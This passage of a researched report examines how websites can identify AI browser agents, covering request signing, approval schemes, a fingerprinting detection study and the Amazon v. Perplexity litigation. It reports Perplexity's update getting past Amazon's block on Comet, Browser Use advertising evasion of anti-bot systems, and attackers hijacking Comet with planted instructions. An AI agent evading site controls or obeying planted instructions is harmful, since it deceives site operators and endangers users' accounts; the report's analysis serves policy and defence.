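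But many actions don't produce a request of their own. The agent might choose Saturday, select four tickets and untick the donation box while the page stores these choices in the browser. The parent then presses the buy button, and the browser sends everything together. Whether or not that request is signed, it won't show that the agent filled in the order and the parent approved it. Pages also send requests in the background, for example to check whether tickets are still available, and these may have nothing to do with the parent or the agent.

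Leaving the parent's requests unsigned also wouldn't prove that a person made them. An agent could skip the signature on the final purchase, and the aquarium would receive the same kind of request as when a customer presses the button. To show human approval, the request would need to carry a signal that a person clicked, and the draft doesn't define one.

Checking a signature on every request takes computing power, so the draft suggests that a site could check one and then give the visitor a temporary credential for later requests. This could make the confusion worse if the site stored the credential in an ordinary cookie, because a shared browser would also send that cookie with the parent's requests. The aquarium could then record an hour of the parent's own browsing as an agent's.

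A similar problem can arise in a cloud browser when the user takes over to get past a CAPTCHA, because the requests still leave from the provider's computer. Unless the provider turns off signing during the takeover, the site will receive the person's actions with the agent's signature.

The navigator.webdriver flag is no more precise. In *navigator.webdriver active flag has to be bound to the WebDriver*, another Mozilla developer, whimboo, explains that the standard ties the flag to the whole remote-control session. It would stay true even if a person started using the mouse halfway through.

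### Identifying the user and the approval

If a site can't distinguish an agent's clicks from a person's, it could request proof of whom the agent represents and what that person approved. Companies announced two such schemes in the autumn of 2026.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a digital identity company, proposed the Trusted Agent Delegation initiative in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). It offers several levels of user identification, so that a customer doesn't always have to reveal their name. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the initiative includes a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. In Cloudflare's example, the bank could block the client who was guessing passwords and keep serving Ezra's other three clients.

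A hash is a code calculated from other information, and it can distinguish users without naming them. But if an agent sent the same code to every site, the sites could combine their records and follow one person across the web, the kind of tracking Meunier and Major warn about. A different code for each site would reduce this risk but make it harder for sites to warn each other about an abusive user. The proposal is at an early stage. Its backers want to take agent identity to the IETF, but Rijo notes that they haven't named the members of their coalition.

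The second scheme, x401, focuses on approval. A website uses it to ask an agent for proof of who the customer is and what they agreed to. Proof, which developed x401, describes the process in an October 2026 press release, PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*. The agent passes the request to a digital wallet on the person's own device, which displays the terms and signs them if the person agrees. The website can then check the signature, which no longer matches if the agent has changed the amount or another signed detail.

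For the aquarium tickets, this would largely remove the need to know who pressed the buy button. The agent could fill in the entire order, and the parent would approve a list showing two adult and two child tickets for ten o'clock on Saturday. The key would belong to the parent's wallet, not the agent, so the agent's provider wouldn't have to hide its own key on the parent's laptop.

Using Proof's wallet may mean giving up a lot of privacy for such a small purchase. The wallet holds a verified legal identity, which a bank may need before it transfers money, but an aquarium doesn't need it to sell a child's ticket. As with other approval prompts, a parent who doesn't read the date could still sign for the wrong Saturday.

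## How many agents identify themselves, and can websites tell when they do not?

Few agents identify themselves in a way websites can verify, and those that do mostly run in a provider's cloud. Websites can sometimes recognise the others by their behaviour. In one test, a detection system distinguished seven agents from people almost perfectly, but the test used a single purpose-built site, and the system would probably make more mistakes elsewhere.

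### A survey of 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 prominent AI agents by 31 December 2025. The researchers began with 95 candidates, which they found by giving research questions to AI models with web search.

To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue goals that take several steps, act on the world as well as talk, and handle vague instructions. It also had to be publicly available, suitable for general tasks and usable without programming. It had to have either a large audience or an important developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion.

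Only five of the 30 agents mainly operate a browser or a whole device. Another 12 are chat products that can use tools, including ChatGPT agent, and 13 are platforms for automating office work. The results therefore describe well-known AI agents in general and do not cover small or specialised browser agents.

Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demos, and did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

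For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default for telling users or third parties that the agent is an AI. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. So an agent with no documented default might announce itself in every support chat, admit to being an AI only when asked, or pass itself off as the customer.

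Staufer and colleagues blur this distinction when they introduce the figure by claiming that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. The evidence shows only that most developers haven't told the public what their agents do. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* repeats the claim and puts the more careful wording in a footnote.

The researchers also looked at the technical signals that agents send to websites:

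| Signal | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes a stable user-agent string and a list of network addresses | 7 |
| The agent uses a string like Chrome's and a home or local network address | 6 |
| The agent signs its requests | 1 (ChatGPT agent) |

These counts leave at least 16 agents in none of the groups. They count products, not visits. If ChatGPT agent was much more popular than the others, a large share of agent visits could have carried a signature even though it was the only product that signed.

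The Cambridge article describes the six agents with browser-like signals as using code and addresses "designed to mimic human browsing behaviour". That may be unfair to some of them, since any agent running in a person's own Chrome normally sends such signals, whatever its developer intended. The intent is clearer for Browser Use, which Staufer and colleagues found advertises its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems.

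### What the large providers do now

More agents sign their requests than at the end of 2025, but the known cases all run in the cloud.

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser. In August 2025, Willison examined a visit from the browser's predecessor and found that the signature covered the page and the type of request. It expired after an hour, and was narrower than the draft standard's example. Website operators may struggle to find the cloud browser in their settings because filtering companies still list it under older names. According to OpenAI, Akamai calls it ChatGPT Agent, while Cloudflare calls it "dots, OpenAI" in one menu and ChatGPT Operator in another.

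OpenAI's instructions to websites cover only the cloud browser, and as Maynard reported, its agent does not sign its requests when it runs on the customer's computer. Atlas, OpenAI's retired browser, was no easier to identify. *ChatGPT Atlas*, a profile by the bot-detection vendor HUMAN Security, lists it as having no authentication and a generic Chromium user-agent string.

Google also added the name Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for checking signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog*. Google signs only some Google-Agent requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well. A site that rejected every unsigned Google-Agent request would therefore block some genuine ones.

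The signature, like the name, is for agents on Google's own infrastructure, so a site can't count on it to reveal auto browse. A site that recognises Google-Agent also can't assume it will follow robots.txt, the file in which sites ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Google says visitors of this kind generally ignore the file because a user requested the visit.

Anthropic and Perplexity publish names for their automated visitors, but these names can mislead sites about how much the companies' browser agents disclose. Staufer and colleagues recorded three names for Anthropic (ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot) and found that the company published no fixed list of addresses. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude in Chrome and Comet, they saw some requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. Those requests came from the companies' servers, while the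 agents did their tasks in local browsers, so a site that blocked both names could still serve both agents.

Wang and colleagues list Perplexity's Comet among the agents that do not use Web Bot Auth. Perplexity has argued that its assistants work "just like a human assistant" and so need not follow rules written for crawlers. Amazon has challenged that position in court.

The evidence on Microsoft is thinner, and it does not settle what an agent in the company's Edge browser sends to websites. The Index includes Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents, but ChatGPT agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues also found that business platforms generally leave customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

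| Provider | Agents in the provider's cloud | Agents in the user's own browser | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs requests | No signature, according to Maynard | 2026 |
| Google | Publishes a name and addresses, and signs some requests | No known signal from auto browse | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Publishes names for its crawlers and page fetchers | No known signal from Claude in Chrome | End of 2025 for the names, 2026 for the extension |
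| Perplexity | Publishes names for its crawlers and page fetchers | Comet does not sign | 2026 |
| Microsoft | Copilot Studio did not sign | Unclear | End of 2025 |

### Recognising agents by their browser and behaviour

If an agent sends no signal, a website can try fingerprinting, which means inferring the kind of visitor from browser properties or from patterns of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told the University of Cambridge that websites can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. The May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues suggests this is too pessimistic, at least under controlled conditions.

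The researchers built a website with pages for booking a flight, shopping and taking part in a forum. Each visitor received a separate copy at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced which data. They ran 1,000 trials, divided equally among the three tasks, with each of seven agents: Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern.

For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. (That should give 504 sessions, though the paper reports 546.)

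Scripts on the site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers used 80% of the sessions to train a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, and tested it on the other 20%. The classifier labelled each test session as either a human or one of the seven agents.

Wang and colleagues report three scores. Precision is the share of the sessions attributed to Comet, for example, that really came from Comet. Recall is the share of Comet's sessions that the classifier found. The F1 score combines them:

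F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1 on all three.

| Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser features | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The F1 column appears to average each category's own score, which is why it doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

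With browser features alone, the classifier missed about 16% of sessions in the average category, mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude in Chrome looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. The classifier labeled all three as Atlas, but it did not mistake the students for agents.

Behaviour was far more revealing, and the score for behaviour alone is consistent with one mistake in about 1,500 test sessions. The students typed more slowly and less regularly than the agents, and scrolled and used the mouse differently. The agents also differed from one another, partly because their developers use different software to operate web pages.

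### Would it work on a real shop's website?

The perfect score for the combined classifier probably overstates how much browser features would help. The students used their own computers, while the five local agents ran on the researchers' machines, so a feature that seemed to indicate an agent may only have indicated one of those machines. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents could share browser fingerprints in practice. If the parent buying aquarium tickets uses Claude in Chrome, for example, the aquarium's website will receive the same screen size, fonts and time zone as when the parent visits alone.

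Behaviour has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the task. The researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third:

| Task left out of training | F1 from behaviour | F1 from both |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |

The classifier did much worse on an unfamiliar kind of page when it used behaviour alone. Adding browser features recovered most of the loss, but the agents were still running on the same machines, so this result too may not hold on customers' computers. The F1 scores also don't show how many of the new mistakes involved people.

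The classifier could recognise only the agents it was trained on. It would put an eighth agent in one of its existing categories, possibly the human one. Each session was also run entirely by a person or entirely by an agent, so the study doesn't show what would happen when Gemini fills a basket and the parent presses the buy button.

A site that wants to act during the visit needs to identify the agent quickly. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of information, but took about three minutes with behaviour alone. By then, most agents had finished the task. An aquarium that relied on behaviour alone might therefore not identify an agent with confidence until the agent was paying.

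Detection may also get harder as agents change. ChatGPT agent's browser fingerprint varied during the study. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents were trying to avoid detection, but they expect an arms race as agents behave more like people. A detection system would need fresh examples of each new version of an agent, and its operator might not know that an agent update had made the system less accurate.

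### Why Cloudflare stopped only one agent

Wang and colleagues also placed their site behind Cloudflare's free service, switched on its two controls for blocking AI bots and sent the seven agents to do the same tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks.

The researchers think Cloudflare probably detected Manus because Manus identifies itself, since Cloudflare lists it in its directory of verified bots. If so, Cloudflare's one success is little evidence that it can detect agents that don't identify themselves.

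ChatGPT agent signed its requests and still got through. Cloudflare could recognise it, since Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists it as verified and gives the address of its public keys. Cloudflare did block some requests from ChatGPT-User, another of OpenAI's automated visitors. The most likely explanation is that the free controls were aimed at crawlers and similar bots and did not cover browser agents. OpenAI's current instructions describe a separate Cloudflare setting for "Personal Agents", which a site could use to block the cloud browser.

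The researchers' own classifier had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained it on thousands of sessions from these same agents on this same site, whereas Cloudflare's controls had to work on any website. They also measured whether Cloudflare blocked an agent, a stricter test than whether it recognised one. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid bot management, which may do better.

The test does show that a small site can't rely on a "Block AI Bots" switch to keep browser agents out. Companies already sell more specialised tools. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), another study of fingerprinting web agents, cites a June 2026 announcement from the company Fingerprint about a product that detects AI assistants.

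### How a small error rate can affect many people

Even an accurate detector can mislabel many people if most visitors are human. Suppose the aquarium's site gets 100,000 visits a month and agents make 1% of them. Its detector catches 95% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. These figures are invented for illustration.

The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 agent visits and 990 of the 99,000 human visits as automated. More than half of the flagged visits therefore come from people, even though the detector classifies 99% of human visits correctly.

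The general formula is:

share of flagged visits that are human = f × (1 − p) ÷ [f × (1 − p) + d × p]

Here p is the share of visits that agents make, d is the share of agents the detector catches, and f is the share of people it wrongly flags. The next table keeps d at 95% and varies p and f, again with illustrative figures.

| Visits by agents | People wrongly flagged | Agent visits flagged | Human visits flagged | Human share of flagged visits |
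|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |

The same detector is therefore much more reliable on a site that agents visit often. The share of visits that come from agents will vary widely between sites. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots of all kinds accounted for 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025. The share for browser agents must be smaller, because that estimate includes crawlers that collect text for search engines and model training.

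The aquarium can't tell from the study which row of the table applies to it. The combined classifier flagged none of the students, but its test set contained only about 109 human sessions. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 109 sessions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%. Among 99,000 human visits, that rate would produce nearly 2,700 false alarms. The uncertainty is even greater because each student contributed several sessions and the students may not resemble the aquarium's customers.

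Errors may also affect some people more than others. A classifier trained on undergraduates learns how one mostly young group uses a computer. People who navigate by keyboard, dictate text, use a screen reader or let a password manager fill in forms could produce patterns that look automated. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this, and a site should do so before using such a system to turn anyone away.

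The harm from a false alarm depends on what the site does next. If the aquarium is only estimating how much of its traffic comes from agents, it can correct for a known error rate. If it asks flagged visitors to confirm their order by email, 990 people a month lose a minute or two. If it refuses to sell them tickets, it loses real customers, most of whom won't know why the site rejected them.

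## What have the courts decided about agents that do not identify themselves?

A website that can't reliably detect agents may go to court to keep them out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant shops in users' Amazon accounts. In August 2026, an appeals court ruled that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the US law against hacking, because Comet's users were the ones entering Amazon's computers. The court didn't decide whether Comet should have identified itself, and the lawsuit continues.

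### Amazon's warnings and the first injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon Store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, recounts what happened next from Amazon's complaint, so this is Amazon's version. Amazon said it required all AI agents to act transparently in its store, and that Comet wasn't permitted there. A Perplexity executive replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", which contradicted the company's own marketing. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September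 and sued in November.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' password-protected accounts. Perplexity wanted Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Chesney refused because she didn't have enough information to estimate those losses, PPC Land reported.

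Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the ban on hold before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Whose permission counts?

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law that makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do. Amazon also had to prove that Perplexity obtained information that way and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon brought a similar claim under a California law, the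 Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

Perplexity's users had let the assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. Chesney found that the users' permission couldn't replace Amazon's. By this reasoning, an agent's provider would need an aquarium's consent for the agent to use a parent's account there, even if the parent had allowed it.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported her view. Facebook users had voluntarily shared their login details with another company. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the court held Facebook could still block the company, and that the company broke the CFAA by continuing to access the site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. Amazon had also sent Perplexity such a letter.

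### Why the appeal court looked at the user instead

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction without deciding whose permission counted. It first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity would need permission under the CFAA only if it had accessed them.

The answer depended on how Comet works. Like most agents, its assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and carries out the instructions the servers return. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the court found on the evidence before it that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers.

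Amazon argued that this description understated Perplexity's role, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant inside customers' accounts. Perplexity compared the assistant to ordinary browser features that act for a user, such as address autofill, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

The court sided with Perplexity. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and decided that Perplexity didn't do this by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing the system either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person". By this reasoning, the user was the one who accessed the system.

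The most debatable step is the court's decision to treat the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing the site. Calling the assistant a tool doesn't settle who is using it, and the court acknowledged that two parties direct it. *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes the court's statement that the assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". When the parent asks for four aquarium tickets, they choose the goal, but the provider's model chooses nearly every click. A different court could reasonably have decided that both the user and Perplexity were accessing the site.

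The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. They didn't want to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI assistant, since users might be guilty of helping if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers.

The California claim failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the court said the law still focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. Amazon could argue that a company whose servers choose each click causes the access, but the court ruled that the two claims "rise and fall together".

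The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges considered this too abstract. Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

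### How Comet differed from earlier software

The court said *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first going through a user's computer. Ropes & Gray add that the 2016 decision focused on permission and assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers.

Comet had more in common with a browser extension made by BrandTotal, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users' computers. In a 2022 case, a court declined to treat this as access by BrandTotal. Comet's assistant was more active, since it clicked and typed, but neither company's servers contacted the website.

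| Software | What it did on the website | Whose computer contacted the website | Did the company "access" it under the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company's | Yes, though the court assumed this |
| BrandTotal's extension | Collected data already sent to the user | The user's | No |
| Comet's assistant | Found products and placed orders | The user's | Probably not |
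| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Carries out a user's tasks | OpenAI's | No ruling |

*Power Ventures* is still good law. Kieran McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the appeal ruling but noted that it didn't overturn *Power Ventures*. His *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) describes the ruling as a narrow one that distinguishes the facts of the two cases.

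### Would a remote browser get the same result?

The ruling probably offers less protection to an agent whose browser runs in the provider's cloud. Lawyers at Cooley think agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry greater legal risk. The appeal court said more direct communication with a website's servers might change the outcome, but it didn't have to decide such a case.

OpenAI presumably couldn't use Perplexity's simplest defence if a website sued over ChatGPT's cloud browser, because the requests come from OpenAI's computers. It could still argue that the customer accesses the site by giving the task, and that OpenAI only supplies the equipment.

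Copyright law provides some support for that argument. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a case about Cablevision, which offered video recording as a service. The court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. An agent makes many more choices than a video recorder, though, so a court might not accept the comparison.

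OpenAI might also have a better argument that its agent had permission. Its cloud browser signs its requests, so the aquarium can recognise and refuse them. If the aquarium checks the signature and lets the agent in, the aquarium would have trouble claiming later that the visit was unauthorised.

The ruling may still lead providers worried about the CFAA to choose designs that disclose less to websites, though the court didn't set out to encourage this. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. A provider could follow that advice by running its agent in the customer's browser, where agents generally don't sign their requests.

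### What the ruling leaves open

Perplexity avoided the injunction because the court didn't consider it the party accessing Amazon. The ruling doesn't give agents a right to go unlabelled, for example by leaving out the user-agent string. A future court could accept the same reasoning about access and still hold that a contract or a different law requires a provider to identify its agent.

The Ninth Circuit also didn't decide whether Comet's visits were authorized or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. ZwillGen's lawyers explain that it didn't need to, because Amazon's claim depended on access and was likely to fail without it. The court was only predicting who would win on the evidence so far, and a trial could bring out new facts about how Comet works.

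The court also didn't say how much control a provider can have before it is treated as the one accessing the site. It said only that other facts, or more control by the developer, might lead to a different result. Suppose the parent tells an agent to "plan something nice for Saturday", and it chooses the aquarium, opens an account and buys the tickets. The parent has chosen much less than someone who names a product on Amazon. Goldman worries that courts will reach inconsistent answers and that companies will spend a lot of money defending themselves.

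### New claims after the appeal

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. It argued that the three judges should have deferred to the district court's findings of fact and had wrongly refused to follow an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). Amazon also claimed that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the request on 10 September, so the August ruling stands.

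On 21 September, Amazon returned to the district court with an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeal judges. This could be important because the judges relied on a particular account of what those servers did.

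Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Such a claim could fit the August ruling well. If the person using Comet on Amazon's site is the one who accesses it, Amazon can argue that Perplexity itself accessed the site when its employees tested the product there.

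The judge later removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026), possibly because Amazon alleges that Perplexity's servers play a more direct part on those devices. If so, the case could produce the first ruling on an agent that doesn't work entirely through the user's own browser.

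Amazon hasn't won these claims and still has to prove the facts in its complaint. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that those facts are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law.

### Can a website enforce its own terms?

A website may find its terms of service more useful than the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through Amazon's user terms.

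In September 2026, Amazon invoked those terms against another agent, Meta's new AI assistant Muse. Amazon began showing people who sent Muse to shop on its site a notice that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions. Constantin reports that Amazon started blocking Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service.

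Amazon complained that Meta's agent, Muse, didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords or payment methods, and that anything users shared was kept in secure storage.

The notice objects to unauthorized agents, which is different from objecting to unlabelled ones. An Amazon spokesperson said shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Amazon had made the same two demands of Perplexity. An agent that met only the first demand would be easier for Amazon to block. Amazon blocked Muse anyway, so it must have had another way to recognise the agent, which a small aquarium might not have.

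A website can lose under the CFAA and still win under its terms, as LinkedIn did against hiQ Labs. hiQ used software to copy information from LinkedIn's public pages, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this wasn't unauthorized access. But the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by copying the data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in a judgment that both sides accepted, with $500,000 in damages for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

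Amazon may find it harder than LinkedIn did to prove breach of contract. The court found that hiQ itself had breached LinkedIn's agreement, whereas Amazon's notice refers to an agreement with its customers. A contract normally binds only those who accept it, so Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the conditions too. It could instead claim tortious interference, or wrongly causing someone else to break a contract. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers list this among the claims the court left open.

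They also mention the federal ban on bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted works, and trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, such as a server. Amazon would probably have trouble applying the ban to the update Perplexity released in August 2025. It would have to show that its barrier protected copyrighted material, and it says it built the barrier to protect customer accounts.

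Ticketmaster succeeded on several legal claims in a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their requests through various network addresses. He asks whether Amazon might likewise win on grounds other than the CFAA, even if Perplexity's users are the ones accessing the site.

Users may also have taken on some of the legal risk. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers under the hacking laws or for breaking its terms. If the aquarium's terms banned unauthorized agents, the parent could break them by asking Claude in Chrome to buy tickets. The aquarium probably wouldn't sue over four tickets, but it might cancel the order or close the account if its terms allowed that.

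Goldman sees a problem whether or not courts enforce such bans. If they enforce every one, people could get into legal trouble by accident unless they check each site's rules. If they refuse, a business may be unable to keep out agents it has clearly told to leave, including some that put its systems at risk. With a notice like Amazon's, customers at least learn of the rule while they can still stop the agent and finish the purchase themselves.

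## Should websites be told when an agent is acting?

Websites have good reasons to want to know when an agent is acting, but few of those reasons require a right to block it. Amazon has asked for both disclosure and the right to block agents. A label makes an agent easy to block, so a company that expects sites to block its agent has little reason to label it. Whether a labelling rule is fair depends largely on what sites are allowed to do with the label.

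### The case for telling the site

Amazon compares shopping agents with businesses that already buy things for other people, such as food delivery apps that order from restaurants, delivery services that shop in stores, and online travel agencies that book seats with airlines. It argues that these companies operate openly and accept a business's refusal to take part, and that Comet should do the same. A business might care about this openness because it then knows whom to contact when something goes wrong, as an airline does when it finds a problem with an agency's booking.

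Four days before the lawsuit, Kaba (2025), one of Amazon's lawyers, sent Perplexity more detailed reasons in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. He argued that identification lets a business monitor agents, restrict harmful behaviour and talk to their developers about problems. He was particularly concerned about security, because researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet with planted instructions.

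Labels would help if, for example, researchers discovered that hidden text in a product review could make one agent send purchases to a stranger. A shop that received labels could hold orders from that agent until the agent's provider fixed the flaw, and contact customers whose earlier orders looked wrong. Without labels, the shop would have to slow down everyone's orders or accept the risk.

Educated Guesswork doubts that security alone explains Amazon's lawsuit, because ordinary browser flaws can do just as much damage. It asks whether Amazon is equally worried about browser makers that are slow to fix those flaws. But it notes that someone could plant instructions for agents in Amazon's own product photos, where a browser maker would struggle to stop them. Amazon could search its pages for such instructions without knowing which visitors were agents.

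Sites that sell ads have a more direct use for labels. Amazon's advertisers pay for people to see their ads, so Amazon has to remove views by agents before billing them, according to the complaint quoted by PPC Land. Amazon says its engineers spent significant time working out how to distinguish Comet from ordinary customers.

A label would make this filtering easier, even without a signature, because a visitor gains little by falsely claiming to be a bot. Fraudsters who inflate ad views wouldn't label themselves, so Amazon would still need a way to detect them. Amazon also has a financial reason to dislike agents that ignore ads, even if they are labeled, because its advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

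Publishers have similar concerns. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents over 2,200 American publishers, supported Amazon in an amicus brief, a filing that advises the court on behalf of an outsider to the case. The Alliance's members sell ads and earn commission when readers follow a link and buy something. The Alliance argues that bots posing as people distort the click and view counts that these payments depend on.

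The brief also objects to bots that copy articles in bulk and add to the cost of running a site. These are real problems, but they have little to do with a subscriber who asks an agent to summarise this morning's paper. A label could even help that subscriber, because the publisher could then let the agent in while blocking bulk copying.

Finally, a label can help a site work out who is responsible for a mistake. In 2024, Perplexity bought products for customers through a small number of its own Amazon accounts, which Kaba says could have made returns difficult. Comet uses the customer's account, so Amazon at least knows whom to refund. But if one agent started ordering 40 aquarium tickets instead of four, the aquarium would see only odd orders from unrelated members. With labels, it could see that the same agent had placed them all and would know which company to call.

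### The case against

Perplexity published its reply, "Bullying is Not Innovation", on the day Amazon sued. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes its central claim: "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon." Perplexity argued that publishers and other companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose. It also accused Amazon of caring more about ads and sponsored results than about making shopping easier.

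Perplexity sells Comet, the assistant it is defending, but organisations with no stake in Comet's sales share some of its concerns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a supporting brief with Mozilla and three other organisations. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) warns that companies will use hacking law to keep out competitors. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare them with products sold elsewhere.

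To illustrate the possible cost, EFF cites an estimate by the legal scholar Charles Duan that weakening airline fare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares rising by more than 20%. A shop that can recognise comparison agents could try something similar, such as refusing to show them its prices.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, were mainly worried about journalists and researchers. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, delayed or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X.

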